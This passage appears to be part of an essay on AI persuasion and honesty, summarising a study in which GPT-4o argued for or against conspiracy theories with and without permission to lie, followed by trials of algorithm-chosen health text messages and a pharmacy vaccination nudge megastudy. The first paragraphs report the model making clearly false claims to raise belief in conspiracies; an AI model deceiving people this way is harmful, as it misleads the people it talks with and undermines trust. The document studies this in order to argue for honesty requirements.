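*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared honest and dishonest means more directly. The researchers had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. When GPT-4o had permission to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. In another study, the researchers told the same model to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points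 but raised it by only 4.6.

Because nearly all the theories were false, the honesty rule hindered the side arguing against them very little and the side promoting them a great deal. That is a strong reason to require honest means even from people who are certain that their aim is good, since they lose little if they are right and the rule limits the damage if they are wrong. Participants' opinions of the AI offered no such protection, because they rated its arguments as stronger when it was promoting the theories.

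The rule did little to reduce the model's effectiveness partly because there were few false claims to remove. Before it applied, only 4.5% of the model's checkable claims against the theories were clearly false, compared with 22.8% of its claims in favour. These experiments were also about beliefs, and evidence is well suited to correcting false ones, but someone on a sofa may already accept every fact about exercise and still not get up.

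Health prompts are meant for people like that. Adrian Aguilera and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, sent text messages to patients with diabetes and depression. Daily steps rose by about 19% among patients when a learning algorithm chose their messages, and by about 2% when the messages were chosen at random. That trial was small, and in the much larger Fitbit trial, the gain over no messages had shrunk to roughly two minutes of walking a day by the second month.

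Both algorithms chose from messages that people had written or checked, so a learning system can evidently do some good without lying. The trials can't show whether lies would have done more good, because neither trial included any, and an ethics committee probably wouldn't approve one that did.

*A 680,000-Person Megastudy of Nudges to Encourage Vaccination in Pharmacies* (2022) may be the closest thing to such a comparison. Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 22 text reminders on Walmart pharmacy customers. The reminders raised flu vaccination by two percentage points on average, and the most successful one told people that a vaccine was "waiting for you". That is true if the pharmacy has vaccines in stock, but some customers may have thought the pharmacy had put one aside for them. A pharmacy could ask customers how they understood the message. If many had misunderstood, it could write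 "we have flu vaccines in stock" instead and measure how many fewer people get vaccinated.
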